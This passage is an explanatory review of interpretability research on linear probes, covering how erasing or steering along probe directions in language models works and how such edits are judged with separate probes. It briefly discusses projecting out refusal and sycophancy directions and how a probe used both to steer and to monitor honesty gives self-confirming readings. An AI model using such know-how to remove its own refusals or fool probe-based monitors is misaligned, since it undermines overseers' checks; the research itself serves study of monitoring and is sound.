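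Accuracy may also change too little to distinguish one penalty from another. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which uses logistic probes to detect hallucinations, varying the penalty 10,000-fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.8%. The paper takes this as a sign that the probe direction is robust, but probes with nearly equal scores can have very different directions, as A and B illustrate. Steering along the probe direction, at one layer and one token position, corrected none of the hallucinations.

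### A case for leaving the penalty out

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice, using ridge regression for prediction but unpenalised regression for steering, because a penalty may shrink or rotate the direction. They fitted linear probes for chemical properties on a network they had trained to compress molecules into 256 numbers and reconstruct them. Steering along the unpenalised directions steadily changed six properties of the decoded molecules, including size and polarity.

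The amount of data may explain why this result differs from those on Llama-2-7B. The molecule dataset has about 794,000 examples, 80% of them for training, which gives up to 2,500 examples per probe weight. Emneby and colleagues had about two per weight. Chance covariances are much smaller with so many examples, but the small transformer shows that an unpenalised probe can fail even without sampling noise.

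Elabid and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe only on prediction. The ridge probes explained 74.1% of the variance on average and the unpenalised ones 70.7%. With 2,500 examples per weight, overfitting should lower an unpenalised probe's score by far less than 3.4 points, so the probes may have differed in more than the penalty, or used less data. Elabid and colleagues were concerned that a penalty rotates the direction. It does, but on Llama-2-7B it rotated the direction towards the one that worked.

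### How far the evidence goes

Emneby and colleagues tested one language model and one property, and even the best penalty gave only partial control. On Llama-2-7B, the square root of the intervention loss was 3.7 decades without an effective edit, 2.7 with the ridge probe, and still 2.5 with DAS. Some of the remaining error may come from people whose birth year the model doesn't know. An edit can also work by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use, so Emneby and colleagues swapped in values from real inputs.

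The penalty was chosen using the same interventions on which its loss is reported, which makes the ridge results look slightly too good. Choosing among a dozen penalties is unlikely to explain a fall in loss from 13.7 to 7.1, but the small gap between ridge and DAS is less certain. Layer 8 was also chosen because ridge probes edited best there, so the comparison leaves out any other layer where the unpenalised probe might have done better.

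Emneby and colleagues give a formula for the weights that applies to least squares, but most probes are logistic, and they leave those to future work. A strong penalty makes a logistic probe's weights proportional to the covariances, much as it does for least squares. With a weak penalty, logistic regression has no such simple formula.

A researcher can still use the same procedure with a logistic probe by fitting it at a range of penalties, editing the network with each fitted probe, keeping the penalty whose edits come closest to the correct output, and reporting the result on new interventions. This is straightforward for birth years, which are on record. For honesty or sycophancy, there is no formula for the correct output after an edit, so the researcher needs another way to measure whether the edit worked.

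## Why deleting a probe's direction does not delete the information

When the correct output after an edit is unknown, researchers often delete the probe direction while the network runs and measure whether its performance falls. The argument usually goes like this:

1. A linear probe with direction v predicts a property from a layer's activations.
2. Erasing v at that layer either lowers the network's performance or leaves it unchanged.
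3. The network therefore needed the property, or did not need it.

The third step depends on the unstated premise that the layer no longer contains the property after the erasure. Jiang (*Refit the Probe*, 2026) tested this by fitting a new probe to the edited activations and found that the premise is usually false.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes this argument about an unusual response mode in language models, using counts of responses that "derail". Erasing one fitted direction reduced the derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a second run on the other half of the items. Erasing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses in the two runs. The paper concludes that the fitted direction carries most of the behaviour. The random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation, so this is good evidence that derailing depends on the fitted direction.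 But the remaining derailed responses could come from a second copy of the same information or from an unrelated cause, and the test can't show which.

### Two copies of one property

Jiang illustrates the problem with a layer that has two coordinates, both equal to the property y, so h = (y, y). If the fitted probe uses only the first coordinate, erasing its direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now outputs the same score for every input, but a new probe can recover y perfectly from the second coordinate.

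The effect on the network depends on which copy the later layers use. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use y. If they use the first, performance collapses. This shows that the network relies on the first coordinate, but not what happens when y is unavailable, because y is still in the layer.

Information can survive erasure even when no other direction holds an exact copy of it. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the class averages differ by (1, 0) and the best classifier points along (1, −0.9), with an AUROC of 0.95. Erasing that direction leaves the coordinate along (0.9, 1). The class averages still differ by about half a standard deviation there, so a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63. A layer with hundreds of coordinates has many more directions in which the information can survive.

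Jiang ran the refitting test on five kinds of small network: transformers, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each had four layers and 128-entry activations. Jiang trained them on three tasks, with four random seeds for each combination:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd.
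- S₃: the result of applying a sequence of rearrangements to three objects.
- Dyck: how deeply nested the current position is in a string of brackets.

The new probes did as well as the old ones. On Dyck, probe accuracy at the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after the erasure. On Parity, probe accuracy at Mamba's last layer was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, erasing one direction changed the probe's accuracy by at most 0.02. A Dyck probe has several directions because the task has 11 classes, and erasing all of them didn't remove the information either. Yet erasing just one direction on Dyck reduced the networks' own accuracy by up to about a third.

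After a probe's direction is deleted, a new probe has to be fitted to check whether the information remains, because the original probe's score alone can make the erasure look largely successful when it was not. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) erased directions associated with the language a maths problem was written in from four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In three of the models, the original probe's accuracy at picking the right language out of 11 fell to between 24% and 36%. Newly fitted probes stayed above 99.7% in all four.

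### Iterative nullspace projection

If one deletion leaves the property decodable, a natural response is to keep deleting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the property.
2. Project its direction out of every activation. (With more than two classes, the classifier has several directions, and this step removes all of them.)
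3. Fit a new classifier to the projected activations.
4. Repeat until no new classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and together they span the subspace to erase. For h = (y, y), the first round might remove the first coordinate and the second round the second. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove the distinction between male- and female-associated words from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%.

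The number of erasure rounds is not a reliable count of the dimensions that the network uses for a concept, as *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows. For example, let S and N be independent random numbers, and let the label be whether S is positive. With coordinates (S, N), the probe direction is (1, 0), and one round removes all information about the label. The coordinates (S + N, N) contain the same information, but the best probe direction is now (1, −1). Erasing it leaves a multiple of S + 2N, which still helps to predict the label, so the method needs a second round. That round also deletes N, which is unrelated to the label.

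### Amnesic probing and its controls

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this kind of erasure to remove linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and then measured how well it could still predict words. The model could see the word it had to predict, so it scored about 94% without any erasure.

"Amnesic Probing" used two controls. The first erased the same number of random directions, because deleting enough of any activation will damage a network. The second gave the model back the true labels of the erased property and retrained its output step. If performance returns, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

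| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After erasing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
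| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could decode quite accurately where phrases start and end, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure, though six is a small sample.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so erasing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and erasing random directions instead lowered word accuracy almost as much. Giving the labels back raised word accuracy only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other useful information.

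### When no linear probe can succeed

Iterative projection removes so many directions because it relies on classifier weights, which cancel noise as well as carry the signal. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that a property is linearly erased, meaning no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equivalently, the property must have zero covariance with every entry of the activation.

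If all classes have the same average activation, a linear probe can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant score, for any convex loss such as logistic or squared loss. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class average, so equal class averages give every class the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score. Conversely, if the class averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the logistic loss.

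Erasing the difference of means d is therefore enough for a property with two classes. In the example with correlated noise, erasing (1, 0) leaves only x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so a new probe gets an AUROC of 0.5. Jiang's refitting result concerns probe weights. Because Parity has two classes, erasing the difference of means would have passed the same test, at least on the data used to compute the means.

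Plain projection changes the activation more than necessary. The method that Belrose and colleagues propose, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change. For two classes its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d

where μ is the overall average and w is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹d. The edit uses the best classifier to estimate how much to subtract and the difference of means to decide in which direction. In the example, with coordinates measured from their averages, LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.9x₂, the best estimate of its noise. The mean squared change is 0.44 for equally common classes, against 1.25 for setting x₁ to zero.

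Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with these methods. Mean projection erases the difference between each class's average and the average of the other classes. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, with the result of erasing an equal number of random directions in brackets.

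| Property | Iterative projection (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases. For grammatical relations, the method used 779 directions, and removing that many random directions leaves nothing of a 768-dimensional activation. Mean projection and LEACE used only 41. With these methods, erasing any of the three properties still did more damage than removing random directions, but the loss from erasing grammatical relations shrank from 85 points to between 7 and 15, so most of the original loss came from removing other information.

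Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still predict tokens from their frequencies alone, which would give a loss of 2.66. Even LEACE must therefore have caused some other damage in Pythia.

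### Erasing a subspace reverses the conclusion

Jiang repeated the erasure tests on whole subspaces, using iterative projection to remove up to 100 directions in the small networks. On Parity and S₃, erasing the subspace lowered accuracy by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. Erasing a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which on its own would suggest that the networks didn't use the properties.

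Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the tasks and tested them. Their activations have 768 entries, and the limit was 256 directions. In the table, a loss of 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The figures are averages over four seeds.

| Network and task | Directions erased | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probe subspace | Loss, random subspace |
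|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Parity | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Small Mamba, Parity | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Small transformer, Dyck | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 256 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 256 | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

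The Dyck rows show why the random control must be the same size as the probe subspace. Erasing 100 of 128 dimensions at random destroys more than half of the small transformer's performance. Erasing 32 gives a much clearer comparison, with 0.83 for the probe subspace and 0.04 for a random one.

Many of the erasures were incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained networks reached chance before the limit, so most of the new probes could still decode something. Results also varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia-160M on Parity and 0.40 for the small Mamba. Jiang advises against drawing conclusions from any single row.

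In one small Mamba network, erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance on Parity without hurting the network's performance. This is puzzling because the erasure was at the last layer, followed only by normalisation and the output step. If the output step is linear, as it usually is, it should depend on the same information that the new probe failed to detect. A fault in that run may explain the result better than the network not needing the information.

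An appendix to *Refit the Probe* also raises some doubt about how sharp the reversal is. It reports losses on Parity from erasing a single direction of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, far above the 4.9% maximum in the main text, and does not explain the difference. The claim that single-direction erasure made the representations look unused depends on these figures, but the refitting result does not.

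### Removal also damages correlated properties

Jiang considers the losses in the pretrained models to be lower bounds, since complete erasure should cause larger losses. That would be true if the erased directions contained nothing else the network needed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that condition.

Suppose one coordinate, m, represents a person's profession and another, g, represents gender, and the two are correlated in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for gender can put weight on m even if g alone would classify every example correctly. The proof applies to classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If m helps separate those examples, using it widens the margin.

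If the probe direction is (0.6, 0.8), erasing it turns m into 0.64m − 0.48g. A classifier that used only m now receives a mixture of m and g. For someone with m = 1 and g = 2, its input changes from 1 to −0.32, so its answer flips. A researcher running an amnesic probing experiment would see performance drop and wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a given property. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Its training examples either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so it had no reason to rely on those words. Iterative projection still reduced the classifier to random guessing on every dataset in which negation and contradiction were correlated. Random-direction controls don't protect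 against this error, because random directions are unlikely to align with the correlated property.

LEACE can't fully avoid the problem either, because two correlated properties usually share part of their difference of means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. Using LEACE to remove information about the tube made the diagnosis harder to predict, but left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

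He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the two labels are associated. A linear eraser can hide the property both across all patients and within each diagnosis only if it also removes every linear trace of the diagnosis. Their alternative hides the property only within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the tube remains predictable from the diagnosis.

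### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even perfect linear erasure can leave a property fully present in nonlinear form. In the earlier XOR example, both classes have the same average activation, so LEACE would change nothing. Real activations also keep nonlinear traces. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words to 49.3%, a small nonlinear network still classified 85.0% of them correctly.

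A network may use these traces, and later layers can make the property linearly decodable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the erasure. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object is, but after the next attention step that measure was nearly as decodable as before. The network might have recomputed the old representation or formed a different one.

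If erasing a property at one layer leaves the output unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't need the property. Erasing it at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did, prevents it from being linearly recovered between layers but changes the network much more.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. If a probe scores at chance on those examples, that shows the algebra worked, but not that the erasure holds on new examples. Punglia and colleagues fitted their language directions on one set of maths problems and tested them on another, which may be one reason the new probes recovered the language so easily.

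### Where to read and where to erase

An erasure test is also meaningless if the probe and the edit use different activations, which can easily happen when comparing architectures. Common software for Mamba returns a block's output and the residual stream separately, and they must be added to get the stream after that block. Saving only the residual stream gives activations from one block too early. For Pythia, the last saved activation comes after a final normalisation step, while an edit to the last block comes before it. Jiang previously found no layer in the pretrained Mamba where erasure did much harm, but this was because the probe and the edit used different vectors.

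With that mistake corrected, Jiang erased each layer's probe direction in turn on Dyck. Layers are numbered from zero, and losses are given as percentages, with standard deviations across four seeds.

| Network | Layer with best probe | Loss from erasing there | Layer with largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
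| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |

In all three models, erasing the direction had the largest effect at an earlier layer than the one with the best probe, as is often the case for steering. The gap is less striking for Pythia-160M, whose probes were already close to perfect from layer 6 onward. On Parity, that model's largest effect and best probe were at the same layer. Since these tests erased only one direction, they measure how sensitive each layer is to that deletion and can't show where the network needs the property.

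Erasing a direction can also cause almost no loss because activations hardly vary along it, and unpenalised probes tend to find such directions. In pretrained Mamba on Parity, activations varied no more along the probe direction than along a random one, and erasing it caused a loss of 0.02%. Jiang therefore compares the variance along each probe direction with the variance along random directions before interpreting the result of erasing a single direction.

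### Detecting, steering and silencing

Researchers can use a direction to detect a behaviour, to steer it, or to silence it by projecting the direction out. A forum study from April 2026 tested these uses separately, comparing directions found by difference of means and by logistic regression for refusal and sycophancy in several language models. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering along them changed how often it occurred. Projecting them out silenced the behaviour much less consistently.

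In Llama-3, erasing either the logistic direction or the difference of means reduced refusals, but only erasing the difference of means reduced sycophancy. In Gemma-2, erasing the logistic direction reduced refusals, while erasing the difference of means raised them by 3 percentage points. The study attributes this to a confound, such as formality, that differs between the two classes and varies a lot within each. When the main direction of variation within classes was removed and the difference of means was refitted, erasing the refitted direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

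The study presents silencing as the test of whether the model needs the direction. A successful result shows that the behaviour is sensitive to that deletion. But a failure to silence is ambiguous, as in the example h = (y, y), because the model may be using another copy of the information or rebuilding it in a later layer. A direction that detects and steers but doesn't silence could therefore still be one of several that the model uses.

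## Judging an intervention with a separate probe

After erasing or steering along a direction, a researcher needs to know whether the intended property changed and what else changed with it. The probe that supplied the direction can't show either, because the edit changes its score by construction.

### Why a probe cannot certify its own edit

Adding a multiple a of a probe's weight vector w to the activation raises the probe's score by a‖w‖², which depends only on a and w. RAPTOR's 100% success rate came from this arithmetic. Suppose w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖² = 25, and a reply scores −2.5, which a logistic probe converts to a 0.08 probability that the reply is honest. Adding 0.2w raises the score by 5 and the probability to 0.92, even if every later layer ignores both coordinates.

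The same problem arises when a developer steers a model towards honesty and then monitors it with the same probe. At the edited layer, steering adds a constant, a‖w‖², to every reading, and the developer could subtract it. But the residual stream carries the added vector forward, and later layers may shrink, rotate or amplify it. A similar probe at a later layer therefore reads a mixture of the steering vector and the network's response to it.

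The output of a second probe with weights u changes by a(w·u) instead. This change is 4.8 for u = (4, 3) and zero for u = (4, −3), so the two probes can disagree. For a given a, the change at the edited layer is the same for every input and depends only on the two weight vectors. It therefore shows whether a probe fitted on other data has a similar direction, but not whether later layers respond to that direction.

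### Splitting the data three ways

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a procedure for judging edits with separate probes. They tested it on BERT, which had to choose between "locks" and "lock" to complete sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door". The verb should agree with the subject, "boy", regardless of whether the noun just before the verb, "keys", is singular or plural. A good edit would change how BERT represents the subject's grammatical number without changing how it represents the other noun's.

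The sentences came from a corpus of more than a million English Wikipedia sentences. Canby and colleagues used 40% of them to fit evaluation probes, 40% to fit intervention probes and 20% for testing. The evaluation probes therefore can't reproduce errors caused by the intervention probes overfitting particular sentences.

Separate data would not be enough, because the two nouns tend to agree in number. In the test sentences that have a second noun, it is plural after about 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe fitted on correlated properties can put weight on both. If the evaluation probe for "keys" also responded to the subject, an edit that changed only the subject would appear to have damaged "keys". If the subject's probe also responded to "keys", an edit that changed "keys" instead could appear to have changed the subject. Canby and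 colleagues therefore fitted the evaluation probes on a random subset in which the two numbers are independent, while keeping the overall shares of singular and plural the same.

The intervention probes were deliberately fitted on data that still contained the correlation. Researchers often can't remove such correlations, so an intervention probe fitted on ordinary data gives a more realistic picture of the collateral damage.

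### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

The measures compare probabilities from the evaluation probes, using the total variation distance

δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Completeness measures how fully an edit changed the target property. If the edit is meant to write in a new value, then

C = 1 − δ(p_after, p_goal)

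where p_goal puts all the probability on the new value. For a property with two values, C is simply the probability that the evaluation probe gives the new one. If the edit is meant to erase a property with k values, the goal is equal probability for each, and

C = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] δ(p_after, p_equal)

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the lowest possible score 0.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changed another property:

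S = 1 − δ(q_after, q_before)/m

Here q is the evaluation probe's output for that other property, and m is the largest shift possible from q_before. This selectivity is unrelated to the control-task gap that Hewitt and Liang gave the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, each averaged over the test examples:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and after the edit the evaluation probe for the subject gives "plural" a probability of 0.90, so C = 0.90. The probability of "plural" for "keys" falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The distance is 0.20 and the largest possible shift is 0.80, so S = 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Reliability is 0.82.

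The harmonic mean penalises an edit that does well on only one measure. If the probability of a plural subject starts at 0.03, changing nothing gives a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0.03. The ordinary average of these is 0.52, but their harmonic mean, the reliability, is 0.06.

### AlterRep and gradient-based edits

Canby and colleagues compared two methods that erase a property with four that set it to a new value. The erasing methods were iterative nullspace projection and RLACE, which searches for a small subspace whose removal makes linear classifiers predict the property as poorly as possible.

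AlterRep uses the classifiers from iterative nullspace projection. It first sets the activation's value along each classifier's direction to zero, as nullspace projection does, and then moves the activation to the side of the boundary that matches the intended label. For example, suppose the value along a unit direction is 2, where positive means singular and negative means plural. Nullspace projection changes the value to 0, and AlterRep then changes it to −2α, where α sets the strength of the edit.

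The other three methods use the gradient of a nonlinear probe, which shows how to change each entry of the activation to make the new value more probable. FGSM moves every entry up or down by the same amount, ε, in one step. PGD takes 40 smaller steps and pulls back any entry that has moved by more than ε. AutoAttack combines several such procedures. All three come from research on adversarial examples, where tiny changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. They could easily change the intervention probe's output without changing much else, so a separate evaluation probe is especially important.

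### Results on BERT

The table shows the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength that gave the highest reliability.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
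| Nullspace projection | erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures, and making an edit stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The selectivity scores are less certain than the completeness scores because the evaluation probe for the second noun was only 88.4% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the subject probe. Always guessing "singular" would be right for 81.5% of the second nouns in the test set.

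AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and nullspace projection 0.33, although both used the same classifiers, so the operation matters as well as the probe. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing a property, as nullspace projection does, has no natural counterpart. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence with a plural subject, but every English subject is either singular or plural, so it is unclear what an activation without number should look like.

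The scoring may also put erasure at a disadvantage. About 70% of the subjects are singular. If the evaluation probe simply output the frequencies in its training data after a perfect erasure, it would give 0.70 and 0.30. These are 0.20 away from an even split, so completeness would be only 0.60. The measured completeness is 0.33, so the scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Leftover copies of the property are another possible cause. In the earlier example with h = (y, y), suppose y is 1 or −1 and the evaluation probe adds the two coordinates. Erasing the first coordinate leaves a score of y, which still has the old value's sign. Moving the first coordinate to −2y gives a score of −y, which indicates the new value. An edit can therefore outweigh a copy it never removed, so a completeness near 1 does not mean the old information is gone.

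The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best scores. Canby and colleagues take the shift between layers as a sign that BERT may represent number nonlinearly in its earlier layers and more linearly near the output, where the final prediction step is linear. Their results suggest that evidence for linear representations in a final layer may not apply to earlier layers.

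### Larger models

BERT is a small, old model, which Canby and colleagues chose because most earlier work of this kind had used it. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to Pythia-70M, which is smaller than BERT. They also introduced HDMI, a method that needs no intervention probe. These are the results on sentences from the same Wikipedia corpus:

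| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M | PGD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
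| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

AlterRep's advantage over the gradient-based methods reappeared on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but not on Pythia-70M. Some intervention probes for Pythia-70M were only about 70% accurate, which made the edits based on them unstable. Khorasani and colleagues edited the final layer by default and did not test nullspace projection, so it is unknown whether larger models show the same pattern across layers or the same gap between erasing and rewriting.

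They also used tasks from CausalGym, where the second property was the type of the last preposition before the missing word. Many selectivity scores on these tasks are exactly 1, and in the gender task every method scored 1.00 on both models. The example for that task, "John walked because", contains no preposition, so the evaluation probe probably had only one value to predict and could not have detected any damage.

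HDMI follows the gradient of the difference between the model's output scores (logits) for the desired and original words. At the final layer, this gradient is a fixed vector d for each pair of words, and adding a multiple a of it raises the difference by a‖d‖². The edit therefore changes the output by construction, just as steering along w changes the score of w. Judging HDMI by the model's output would be circular, so Khorasani and colleagues used only independent evaluation probes.

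### Activations unlike any the probe was fitted on

Evaluation probes are fitted on natural activations, so their readings may be unreliable on edited ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an edit can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre, even though both values came from real inputs. Grant and colleagues tested three common techniques, including edits along a difference of means and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

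Canby and colleagues reply that the network's later layers were not trained on edited activations either, and that they stay fixed during the edit. A fixed probe is therefore a better stand-in for them than one refitted on edited activations. Jiang's refitting test measures whether a new probe can still find any of the information, so it is the right test for someone who wants to hide a person's gender from future classifiers. A fixed evaluation probe estimates how a component trained on natural activations, such as the network's later layers, will respond to the edit.

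This reply justifies keeping the probe fixed, but not trusting its reading, because the probe and the network can respond differently to the same unfamiliar activation. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but such a departure may still change an evaluation probe's reading. They call a departure pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave unused, and a probe fitted on natural activations was fitted without examples of such departures.

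*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two kinds are hard to tell apart because, in a real network, nobody knows which edits succeeded for the right reason. Grant and colleagues partly address this by penalising unnatural activations while DAS searches for its direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty kept edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate.

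### Two probes with the same blind spot

Fitting the evaluation probe on new sentences protects against chance errors, but not against errors that recur in every sample. In the earlier example with components A and B, the later layers use A and ignore B, but an unpenalised probe has weights of 0.25 on A and 10 on B. Steering along those weights to raise the probe's score by 1 moves A by only 0.0025 and B by 0.1, so the network's output hardly changes.

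An unpenalised evaluation probe fitted on plenty of new data would have nearly the same weights, so it would also show an increase of about 1, and the edit would wrongly appear to have worked. A ridge probe with weights of 0.244 and 0.010 would show an increase of only 0.0016. In this case, we can detect the failure by changing the penalty but not by changing the data.

Canby and colleagues mainly used nonlinear evaluation probes, which were the most accurate, and repeated the analysis with linear ones to check whether their results depended on the type of probe. The ranking of the methods at each layer was much the same with both types. But with linear probes, AlterRep and the two erasing methods had lower selectivity, and the erasing methods also had higher completeness. Linear edits thus have more effect on linear evaluation probes, so part of any score reflects how similar the evaluation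 probe is to the probe used to make the edit.

A confound in the dataset is harder to detect. If every malicious prompt contains a telltale word, a random split puts that word in both halves, and both probes can learn it. Fitting the evaluation probe on prompts from another source, with different wording, would be a stricter test. Canby and colleagues made two known properties independent, but this does not control for properties that nobody has labelled. Their selectivity score also covers only the second noun, so an edit could garble the tense or the meaning of the verb without lowering the score, although researchers can add any properties they can label.

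### Comparing the probe's reading with behaviour

An evaluation probe measures the activation, but most edits are meant to change what the network does. Canby and colleagues therefore also passed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's output step. Without an edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of the test sentences. After AlterRep edits of most strengths, it almost always preferred the wrong form. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on the output, mainly because they were more complete.

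The gradient-based methods were an exception. They could lower BERT's accuracy as much as AlterRep, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were much less selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that if a strong edit disturbs many properties at once, a change in behaviour may come from the other properties and not from the target property.

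The agreement between reliability and behaviour also comes from a favourable case, the final layer. Only the output step remains there, and in these sentences the verb form it produces depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. For an edit in an early layer, many computations lie between the evaluation probe and the output, and Canby and colleagues did not measure behaviour for such edits.

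### The right output through an unused pathway

When a network's output disagrees with a probe, the output is not always enough to judge an edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that an edit can produce exactly the right output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 0 times the first coordinate, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output ignores the first coordinate and would respond to the second, but the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

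We now run the network on 1 and try to make it behave as if the input were 5. The last column of the table shows the reading of an evaluation probe with weights (½, 0, ½), which recovers x perfectly from natural activations.

| Edit | Activation | Output | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
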